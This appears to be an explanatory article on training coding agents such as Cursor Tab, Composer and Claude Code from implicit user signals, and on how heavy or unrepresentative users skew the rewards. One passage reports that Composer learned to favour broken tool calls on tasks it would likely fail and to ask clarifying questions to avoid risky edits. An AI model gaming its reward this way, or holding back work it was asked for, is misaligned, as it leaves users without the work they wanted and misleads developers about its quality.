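# Implicit feedback from unrepresentative users and its effect on the AI agents trained on it

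## What implicit feedback is and how agents are trained on it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands, making changes and checking the results, until it finishes or a person stops it. Coding agents are the clearest example of how developers can train an agent on its users' behaviour, because a code editor can record each change the agent proposes and what the programmer does with it.

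Programmers judge a coding agent's work all day but rarely state their judgements. They keep a change, rewrite half of it, undo it, stop the agent, type an irritated message, or close the window. Each of these acts is an implicit signal, which is something a user does in the course of work that a developer reads as a judgement of the agent's output. Explicit feedback is a judgement given on request, such as a star rating or a paid labeller's choice between two answers. Implicit signals cost little to collect and come from people who need the result to work, but somebody has to decide what each one means.

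Most implicit feedback leaves room for error, but some is easy to interpret. In one session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents, the agent said it had fixed a feature and the user replied with a screenshot of it still broken. In another, the user asked for an update to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

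| What the user does | What developers usually take it to mean | An innocent reason it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a proposed change | The change is good | The user plans to check it later |
| Leaves the change in the code | The change held up | Nobody has opened that file since |
| Edits the change by hand | It was partly wrong | The draft was correct and the user changed their mind |
| Undoes the change | It was wrong | The user was comparing two workable versions |
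| Ignores a suggestion | It was unwanted | The user was still reading it |
| Interrupts the agent | It was going astray | The user remembered a detail they had left out |
| Sends a complaint or repeats the request | The agent failed | The original request was unclear |
| Moves on to a new request | The last result was fine | The user gave up on it |
| Leaves the session | The user gave up | A meeting started |

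The rule for recording a signal can introduce errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the method that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, used for its code-completion model. The team modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to log an acceptance when the user presses Tab. If ten seconds pass without a Tab press, or the user makes some other edit, the software logs a rejection. It would therefore log a rejection for a programmer who spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, so the rule penalises careful reading. How often this happens is unknown because the team lacked enough real users and trained against scores from another language model instead.

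Written replies need interpreting too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes using a Qwen language model to label the messages that engineers sent to a coding assistant. The model could count a message as approval if the user accepted a result and went straight to a new requirement, or as rejection if the user rephrased the same requirement. It was instructed to prefer "neutral" when the meaning was unclear. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

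Some of the complaints are debatable. One user pasted an error message about a missing Python module, tkinter, and the labelling model counted it as the assistant's failure, although the module may have been missing from the user's own installation. The labelling model marked only about 0.8% of the negative labels as cases where the user had blamed the assistant unfairly. This is weak evidence that the complaints were fair, because the labelling model was itself a Qwen model and worked from transcripts without the long tool output. The engineers were also all senior staff inside the company, whom the team valued for their clear technical reasoning, while a public product doesn't select its users this way.

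### Cursor Tab: a number for every suggestion

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI features. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the technical accounts of its training use the older name. The editor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Tab is simpler than a full agent, and its training is easier to follow, because each interaction has only one suggestion and one reaction.

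Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the volume at over 400 million requests a day. They train on this traffic with reinforcement learning ("RL"), a method in which a model tries different actions, each action earns a number called the reward, and training makes the better-paid actions more likely. For Tab they give these values:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
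- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

With these values, a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor gives the values as an illustration. Its actual reward is "more complicated" and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

Giving zero reward when the model suggests nothing matters because a completion model can annoy people by suggesting too much. GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant, used a separate filter to limit suggestions. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter scored each case on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and that Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to avoid making unwanted suggestions.

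To do that, its engineers use a policy gradient, a way of estimating which adjustment to the model would raise the average reward. In symbols,

∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to doing it, R is the reward, and E is an average over requests. A suggestion that someone accepted pushes the model towards similar suggestions, and one that someone refused pushes it away. The estimate holds only if the actions came from the model now in training. After each update, therefore, Cursor has to put the new version in front of users and gather fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

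The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users keep, is 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative rise, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from users having fewer suggestions to reject. That helps users concentrate, but it also means that acceptance rate can rise without the tool contributing any more code.

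### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads a project, runs commands and edits files to carry out a task the user describes. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that training on live use removes the need to simulate that person.

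Cursor's training loop starts in the editor, where software turns users' actions into signals. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from work with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and computes new values for all the model's weights. Engineers then run the updated version through test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch any significant loss of ability. If it passes, they deploy it and collect the next round of signals from that version. The cycle takes about five hours, which is long enough to capture most reactions to a proposed edit, because users usually react within an hour. A bug that surfaces a week later comes too late to inform the update trained on that edit.

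Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. These are the most direct public figures on an agent trained this way, and they are modest. Cursor does not give the number of users, the margin of error, or whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages could come from faster responses rather than better code. The test also ran in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model, so people who insist on picking their own model had little part in it.

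The same engineers describe two faults in their reward. At first they discarded every example with an invalid tool call (a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command). Training then favoured broken calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. They fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write, and the engineers had to change the reward to keep the rate of editing from collapsing. They argue that such tricks work less well on real users than in simulation. Still, the first fault came from a decision about which records to leave out, and such decisions seem routine until their effects appear in training.

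Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, shows that by July 2026 the company had removed its pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 and listed Composer 2.5 among its own models. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company added reinforcement learning with targeted textual feedback because it is increasingly hard to work out which part of a run deserves the credit when the run spans hundreds of thousands of tokens. Implicit signals have the same problem, since an annoyed message at the end of a long session shows that something went wrong but not which of several hundred steps was at fault.

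### Why the busiest users count most

The E in the policy gradient is an average over requests. Every recorded decision adds one term to it, whoever made the decision, so a person's influence on the update equals their share of the decisions. This follows from averaging all the records together, even if nobody intends it. Acceptance computed this way is called pooled acceptance.

A hypothetical agent has 1,000 users. Of these, 400 are quick reviewers who make 60 decisions a week each, and 600 are careful reviewers who make 10 each. The quick reviewers supply 24,000 decisions a week and the careful ones 6,000, so 40% of the users supply 80% of the data, and each quick reviewer contributes as much data as six careful ones.

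Now suppose, still in the invented example, that a change in the agent's habits leads quick reviewers to accept one more proposal in every hundred and careful reviewers to accept three fewer. The agent gains 240 acceptances a week from the quick reviewers and loses 180 from the careful ones. Pooled acceptance, which weights every decision equally, rises by 0.2 percentage points, so training will reinforce the change. But the agent is now worse for the careful reviewers, who are six in ten users, and an average that weights every user equally falls by 1.4 points.

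Cursor does not say in either of its two accounts how it weights decisions across users, so we can only infer whether Tab or Composer behaves like this. A plain average behaves this way unless somebody intervenes.

### Four traits that people confuse

"Experienced users" and "power users" are loose terms, and they run together four things that need separate measurements.

Programming experience is how long and how well someone has written software, with or without AI. Time with the tool is how many weeks or sessions have passed since they first used this particular agent. Amount of use is how much they use it now, measured in decisions per week. Scrutiny is how closely they check the output before accepting it. A senior engineer who installed the agent on Monday has plenty of programming experience but almost no time with the tool. A student may have used it daily for a year without ever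 reading a change in full. Scrutiny also varies with the task, and a careful engineer may reasonably accept a script with little checking if she will delete it that evening.

How much a person uses the tool determines how much they count in a pooled average, while how closely they check its code determines how much their acceptances reveal about the code's quality. Programming experience and time with the tool matter for training only so far as they predict use and scrutiny, and how well they do so has to be measured.

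Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code, shows how easily a change in the way users supervise an agent can be mistaken for a loss of scrutiny. New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they use it more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an account of the same study, adds that long-standing users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Many of them seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. A log that counts every automatic approval as an acceptance would make them look like the easiest users to please.

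Cursor's engineers see learning from "real interactions from specific populations" as an advantage of their method, and they are exploring versions of Composer fitted to particular organisations. The method will fit the agent just as readily to a population that nobody chose and that consists mostly of the busiest users. A developer therefore needs to define a target population, the people whose judgement the agent is supposed to satisfy, and compare it with the people who produced the signals. If the two differ, the developer needs to know what goes wrong in training and how much of it can be repaired.

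## Finding out whose signals are in the data

An audit of the training data compares the number of people who use the agent with the number whose reactions reached the training run. People can be missing from the training data, or have little influence on it, for four reasons. The vendor's terms may forbid training on their data. They may use the agent so rarely that their reactions hardly affect an average. They may use it all day without leaving any reaction. Or they may have given up on it before the count began.

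### Who may be used at all

GitHub, the code-hosting company behind Copilot, began training on individual customers' activity on 24 April 2026. It uses data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, and none from the Business and Enterprise plans that employers buy. The data include the suggestions a person accepted or modified, how they moved around a project, and any thumbs up or down. According to heise's *Only with opt-out*, GitHub also leaves out students and teachers who get Pro for free, and users complained that the opt-out applies to the whole account. A freelancer therefore can't withhold one client's confidential work without withholding everything else.

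Before April, GitHub trained on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft. It reports that acceptance rates for the model's suggestions rose in several programming languages, but it doesn't say whose rates these were. If they were those of Microsoft employees, the result shows only that a model trained on a group's data suits that group. GitHub plans to add data from its own employees next.

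Staff at such companies are unusual users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, warns that OpenAI's workers do not represent a typical organisation. They know the newest models well, face no limits on use and share tips with one another.

Three other vendors have nearly the same rule as GitHub. The table combines GitHub's rule with those in Anthropic's *Data usage* (which covers Claude Code), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

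| Coding agent | Does the vendor train on personal accounts? | On business accounts? | How a business account can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | GitHub names no way |
| Claude Code | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | No | The customer chooses to share data, for instance through a partner programme |
| Codex | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, by default | The organisation opts in |
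| Cursor (now Grok Build) | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off | No, by default | A member turns Privacy Mode off, where the administrator allows it |

Of the four, only Cursor has a public figure for how many users its rule excludes. According to Cursor's *Security*, more than 50% of users have Privacy Mode on, and it is on by default for team members. The figure may be out of date, since Willison (2025) already quoted 50% in May of that year. If it still holds, Cursor's models learn from fewer than half of its users, and few of those are on team accounts.

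Employers' own rules keep more professional work out of the data. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using a personal Copilot plan on the university's code unless they disable training and get written approval first. Companies can also add their employees' work to the data. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, lets a firm opt in on behalf of its employees, who then can't change the setting. One contract can add a whole workforce to the data in a day, which may shift the average reaction even though nobody has changed their mind about the agent.

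The accounts that vendors leave out are often the ones where agents do the most work. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026 Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens that organisations' users generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, against 16.5% for individuals. Organisations probably also check code differently, for instance by requiring a second person to approve it, but the token figures don't measure this.

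A vendor can count people whose data it may not train on. OpenAI does not train on organisational accounts by default, but Johnston and colleagues analysed them with automated classifiers that returned only anonymous totals, so no researcher read a message. An audit that leaves such users out of the count of everyone who uses the agent will make the training data look more representative than they are.

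Written rules don't guarantee what the data contain. The Information reported in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* that Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched Grok Bot, a personal agent, in August 2026. An investigation is not evidence that confidential data got through, but it is a good reason to sample training records and check each one against its owner's plan and settings.

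### How much each person contributes

Among the users who remain, a small number account for most of the usage. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the most engaged 10% of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. The average user in that group therefore used close to 18 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

Training averages over users' decisions, and token counts only roughly indicate how many decisions each user made. Hollick found that conversations about C and C++ code used many tokens across many requests, while those about Rust code used many tokens across fewer requests. A Rust programmer's share of the tokens therefore probably overstates their share of the decisions. Cursor has not published comparable figures for accepted and rejected changes, so a developer who wants them has to count the changes.

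The busiest users also do different work. Their accepted changes are more often in Rust, Go and TypeScript, so an agent trained on all users' pooled acceptances will learn most about those languages. Hollick cautions that language is an imperfect measure of the task, since a TypeScript file could hold part of a web page or part of a server.

How concentrated usage looks depends on who counts as a user. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the 28 days they examined, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the group's tokens. Codex users therefore generated at least 19 times as many tokens per person as everyone else. A vendor that trains a single model for both products should count the users of both when it measures how concentrated usage is.

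Heavy users can distort a sample even if each user is counted only once, because they are more likely to be in it. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the test but only half of the population.

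Their general argument starts from p, the chance that a particular user shows up on any one day. Over a test of k days, that user appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A daily user is certain to appear. Someone with a 10% chance each day has only a 52% chance of appearing in a week-long test. The test adds up the effect of a change on the people who came and divides by their number, which leaves out everyone who stayed away and so felt no effect. If f(p) describes how common each value of p is in the whole population, then on average

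measured effect = true effect ÷ S(k), where S(k) = ∫ f(p) [1 − (1 − p)^k] dp

S(k) is the share of all users who appear at least once in a test of length k. It is below 1 in any short test with light users, so the measured effect is too large. For a long enough test, the error is roughly the true effect times f(0) ÷ k, where f(0) represents how common extremely light users are. Doubling the length of such a test therefore only halves the error.

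Wang and colleagues checked this on simulated users whose values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 14-day test, the formula predicts that one user in 15 never appears and that the measured effect is about 7% too large. The true effect was 0.333, so the predicted error was 0.024. The error in the simulation was 0.022. They then corrected the estimate with the jackknife, which meant recalculating the effect with each day left out in turn, averaging the results, and subtracting k − 1 times that average from k times the original estimate. This cancels the part of the error that is proportional to 1/k. The remaining error was −0.002, which is within the noise.

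The correction worked less well when the simulated users also reacted more strongly to the change at first, as people do to something new. In that case, it reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. The team also reports that the corrected estimates came closer to long-term results on several real data sets, but gives no figures.

Training data collected over short periods have the same problem. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer is shorter than a working day, so a single round may miss whole time zones and most occasional users. In the invented example, suppose the quick reviewers use the agent every working day, and each careful reviewer has a 40% chance of using it on a given day. One day's data include all 400 quick reviewers and about 240 of the 600 careful ones, so quick reviewers make up 62.5% of the people in the sample. After five working days, about 553 careful reviewers have appeared,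 and the quick reviewers' share has dropped to 42%, close to the true 40%.

Frequent users' share of the decisions stays at 80% however long the data is collected, because collecting for longer brings in the missing people but doesn't make any of them use the agent more. The jackknife doesn't change this share either. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure the average effect per user per day, and a frequent user's extra active days rightly count in that average. The developer chooses whether those days should also count in a reward, and can use weights to change how much they count.

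### Who leaves a signal

Users don't comment on most of what an agent does. *SWE-chat* contains 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent tool calls, or nearly nine calls per message. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. They were open-source developers whose session logs were public, and people who let strangers read their sessions may react differently from others.

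Users may also say nothing about a change because they haven't seen it yet, since nobody can read three agents' output at once. Over four weeks, 40.4% of users in Cursor's most engaged group opened a new chat at least once while two or more other agents were running, compared with 3.1% of users between the middle of the ranking and the top tenth. The usage records also fit a more favourable explanation that Hollick suggests, that these users work in settings where the agent can run tests and respond to the results with less human help.

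An automatic approval doesn't reflect the user's judgement of the command, because the user chose once, perhaps weeks earlier, to let the agent proceed without asking. A team training on usage data has to mark these approvals separately or leave them out. It can keep later reactions, such as an interruption or an undo, because the user made those.

Ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Claude Code sometimes asks users how a session is going. Anthropic does not train on the answers, and it does not state in its documentation how many people respond. Users can also send reports with the `/feedback` command, and Anthropic may use these reports to improve its products. The command is off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. These customers, many of them presumably companies, are therefore less likely to send reports.

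Rating a response can also bring people back into the data after the eligibility rules have excluded them. If a Codex user has opted out of training and then gives a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for business customers. These people enter the data only through the conversations they rate, so an auditor who finds some business accounts can't conclude that the data covers business use.

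### Who has left

People who gave up on the agent no longer supply signals, though they may have judged it most harshly. In the invented example, a careful reviewer who quits after a bad first week leaves 10 decisions in the data, while a quick reviewer who stays for a year leaves 3,120. If careful reviewers also reject more, the pooled acceptance rate rises each time one of them quits, even though the agent has not improved.

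The jackknife can't correct for users who have already left. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed population in which each user's chance of appearing stays the same from day to day, and they point out that someone with no chance of appearing never enters the test. Their method can therefore adjust for a person who visits once a month, but not for one who uninstalled the software before the test began.

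When users leave, their data sometimes becomes unavailable for later training. Cursor removes a user's data within 30 days of account deletion. It doesn't immediately retrain models that have already learned from the data, but its future models won't use it. JetBrains keeps detailed data for one year after a user stops sharing. These privacy rules are reasonable, but they mean that later training runs lose the complaints of people who left earlier. Opting out has much the same effect, even though the person keeps using the agent. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, collection stops as soon as a user opts out.

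Account and billing records can at least show how many people left. A team can list everyone who used the agent in one week, check who is still using it three months later, and compare the losses between groups. It can also run a check that Wang and colleagues recommend before using their method, comparing the average number of active days per user between people who got the new version and people who kept the old one. A lower average among people with the new version suggests that it is driving them away. In their experience, most product changes barely affect how often people visit, but they were writing about ordinary online experiments, and an agent that breaks someone's project gives that person a stronger reason to stop using it.

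### The audit table

The table below uses the invented example to show what a team should record. It labels the groups by how much they use the agent because that is what a team would see at first. The heavy users are the quick reviewers and the light users are the careful ones, but a team couldn't tell that from the logs.

| What to record | Heavy users (60 decisions a week each) | Light users (10 a week each) | Where the answer comes from |
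|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 400 | 600 | Account records |
| Users the vendor may train on | 400 | 600 | Plans, contracts and privacy settings |
| Decisions a week | 24,000 | 6,000 | Usage records |
| Share of all decisions | 80% | 20% | Usage records |
| Automatic approvals a week | 0 | 0 | Usage records, if the log marks them |
| Users who quit since the last audit | 0 | 0 | Account and billing records |
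| Main kind of work | Unknown | Unknown | A classifier, checked against people's known jobs |
| Why people quit | Unknown | Unknown | Exit surveys and interviews |
| Programming experience | Unknown | Unknown | A survey, or employers' records |
| Scrutiny | Unknown | Unknown | Observation, or a test with faults planted in the code |

Real data would rarely have zeros in those rows, and the losses can compound. Suppose half of the light users work under business contracts that forbid training. Heavy users then supply 24,000 of 27,000 decisions, or 89%. If the log also records each heavy user's 40 automatic approvals a week as acceptances, heavy users account for 40,000 of 43,000 records, or 93%. If 100 of the remaining 300 light users then quit, heavy users' share rises to 95%, although they were 40% of the original users.

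The losses can also offset one another. If the business contracts covered half of the heavy users instead, heavy users would supply 12,000 of 18,000 decisions, or 67%, which is closer than 80% to their share of the people. This case is at least as plausible, since organisations let agents do a larger part of their AI work. A team can't tell the direction of the error from the eligibility rules, so it has to count the decisions each group supplies.

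Usage records alone are not enough to fill the last four rows. JetBrains says it wants detailed data because anonymous telemetry, the automatic reporting of which features people use, doesn't show how the AI behaves on real tasks. Even detailed records leave gaps. For example, the age of an account shows how long someone has used the tool, but not how much programming experience they have.

The kind of work is the easiest of the four to estimate. Johnston and colleagues had a classifier label each Codex request as software development, other work or personal use, and gave each user their most frequent label. They checked the labels against the official job titles of a small sample of employees. The method labeled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. However, it would give a senior engineer and a new graduate the same label,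 and the check covered only employees, whose jobs the company already knew.

How carefully users review the agent's work is the hardest thing to recover from usage records. The time between a proposal and its acceptance is an unreliable measure, because a ten-minute gap could be a careful reading or a coffee break, and someone who accepts within two seconds may have watched the agent write the code. From usage records alone, a team could learn that 400 people supply 80% of the decisions but not whether any of them read the code.

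## How acceptance and interruption differ between kinds of users

The evidence suggests that inexperienced programmers accept more suggestions than experienced ones from autocomplete, which offers a few lines at a time, but accept less of an agent's work. Many people expect them to accept more from agents too, because they are less likely to notice mistakes. If they did, a team could survey its users about their experience and use the answers as a rough measure of how closely they check the agent's work.

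### Programming experience

In 2025 Suproteem Sarkar, an assistant professor of finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) gives Cursor's summary of the results. Junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, and senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. Agent acceptance was about 6% higher, relative to its average, for each standard deviation of experience (a measure of how widely users' years of experience vary). If the average acceptance rate were 50%, developers one standard deviation above the average in experience would accept about 53%.

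Cursor had expected less experienced developers to accept more from the agent. Schulz suggests three reasons why they didn't. Experienced developers may instruct the agent better, for instance by writing custom rules for it. They may be more confident that they can judge its code, and so more willing to accept it. Or they may give it smaller, better-defined tasks.

These explanations have different consequences for training. If experienced developers receive better code, because of their instructions or their choice of tasks, their acceptances are evidence of quality, at least for requests like theirs. If they are only more confident, they may accept code that a junior developer would refuse, and the extra acceptances are not evidence of better code. Schulz offers the explanations as theories and reports no test that distinguishes between them.

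Sarkar also found that experienced developers were more likely to plan an action before asking for code, which fits the idea that they prepare the agent better. The same idea could explain why the pattern reverses for Tab. Tab users write no instructions, so skill at instructing has little effect on what Tab suggests, and junior developers' greater need for help may matter more. This is an inference, because Sarkar's results show the reversal but not its cause.

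Sarkar also found that after Cursor made the agent its default mode, organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests (sets of changes that a team reviews before adding them to a project), relative to the trend in organisations that didn't use it. The rate at which they reversed merged changes did not change significantly. This is mild evidence that people weren't accepting a lot of bad code. But teams only reverse changes when they notice a fault, and the reversal rate isn't broken down by users' experience.

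### Expertise at the task

Years of programming experience are a poor guide to how well someone knows a particular task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

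Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means the model judged that the person achieved their goal and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by people in the same broad occupational group, so the gap is unlikely to come only from experts choosing easier tasks. This gives some support to the idea that capable users get better output and so have more reason to accept it.

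However, the model inferred both the expertise rating and the outcome from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run the tests looks more expert and also adds the evidence needed to count the session as a verified success. The rating also depends partly on who corrects whom, so it partly measures how closely the user checks the agent's work. A knowledgeable user who accepted everything without comment would probably get a low rating.

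Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be better at directing an agent, and may also be more likely to say they got what they asked for. If the second explanation is right, a reward that counts written approval would credit the agent more for work done for managers than for equally good work done for people who don't comment.

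Novices also gave up more often. When sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure without a single line of code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An acceptance rate leaves these sessions out because the user had no code to accept or reject. Unless a team counts abandoned sessions separately, novices can appear to have a respectable acceptance rate while a fair number of them get nothing from the agent.

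An expert's reaction also covers more work. Each prompt in a typical novice session led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work, the model and the people. After Anthropic adjusted for these, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. Even so, an expert's complaint is harder to trace to a single action.

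### Time with the tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

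Acceptance and interruption rates can rise together because interrupting the agent takes the place of refusing its actions. Under manual approval, the agent asks before each action, and a user who dislikes the action refuses it. Under automatic approval, the agent acts without asking, so a user who sees it going wrong has to interrupt it. The same objection may therefore be logged as a refusal from a new user and an interruption from a long-standing one. A team that counts only one of these signals will misjudge one of the groups.

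This substitution probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose that users interrupted at one fixed rate in automatic sessions and another in manual ones, and that both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while the automatic share rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in manual ones:

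0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A gap that wide seems unlikely, so something else about the users or their work probably changes too. Anthropic proposes that long-time users know better when to step in, and that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

It also matters whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action, because a longer turn gives the user more chances to interrupt. If long-standing users' turns ran to 12 actions, as experts' do, and new users' turns ran to 5, as novices' do, then long-standing users would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users once, reversing the per-turn ranking. This is only an illustration, because time with the tool and expertise at a task are different traits, but a team can run the same calculation on its own logs.

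The study also can't fully separate time with the tool from amount of use. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. The right-hand end of the curve therefore represents only very heavy users who kept using the product. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as growing trust, but part of the rise could come from cautious people using the agent less or leaving before reaching 750 sessions.

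An interruption isn't always a criticism. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
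| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions, and none of them necessarily means the agent did bad work. A reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every interruption would penalise the agent nearly twice as often per turn with long-standing users as with newer ones, partly for reasons outside its control. The percentages depend on Claude's interpretation of each session, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy limits.

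### What the user is asked to approve

The same users can seem easy or hard to please depending on what the agent asks them to approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to run a particular action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is reasonable. Anthropic argues that 97% is still high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex. Plans invite more disagreement because they commit the agent to an approach, and a user may reject one just to get a revised version. The interruptions in *SWE-chat* fit this. The call that Claude Code makes when it finishes a plan made up only about 0.1% of all calls but was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often waited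 for the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

Pooling these decisions can make users with identical standards appear to differ. Suppose two users each approve 97% of permission prompts and 61% of plans. One sees 100 prompts and no plans, and has an acceptance rate of 97%. The other sees 100 prompts and 20 plans, and has a rate of 91%. The second user looks more demanding only because they plan more. Sarkar found that experienced developers plan more, so a pooled log could make them look stricter for this reason alone. Computing a separate rate for each type of decision before comparing groups avoids this problem.

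Default settings have a similar effect. When Anthropic collected the data on new and long-standing users, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from users discovering the setting rather than trusting the agent more.

On 14 August 2026, an automated check replaced the user as the default reviewer of each action in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen a different setting. The 20% figure for new users applies to the older default, and a comparison of approval rates from July and September 2026 would mostly measure the change in the product. Comparing business and personal accounts from that period has the same problem, because Enterprise customers did not get the new default at the same time.

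### Individual habits

Developers with similar experience and time with the tool can still differ a great deal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. The tool displayed each suggestion as grey text in the editor, and the developer could accept it with one key, so it was closer to Cursor Tab than to an agent.

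The developer's acceptance rate over the past week was higher for accepted suggestions than for rejected ones, and so was the project's. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code did not differ significantly between the two. Neither did the number of suggestions the developer had received that week, so among the developers studied, those who used the tool most were not noticeably more or less likely to accept its suggestions.

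Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If one developer consistently accepts 30 of every 100 suggestions and another accepts 10, then 30 of every 40 accepted suggestions come from the first developer. The developer's average past acceptance rate is therefore 25% for accepted suggestions and about 19% for rejected ones. Any lasting difference between developers' acceptance rates will produce such a gap. The finding is still useful because it shows that the differences last from one week to the next. It doesn't show whether developers who accept more are less careful or work on code that the tool handles well.

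Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. On the most recent fifth of the data, it was right 97.3% of the time. Always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because their published error rates imply that developers rejected about nine in ten of these suggestions. On a harder test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network scored 92.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

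| What the network could use | Accuracy, real mix of decisions | Accuracy, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| Everything except the developer's past acceptance rate | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Everything except the version of the editor | 89.9% | 82.6% |

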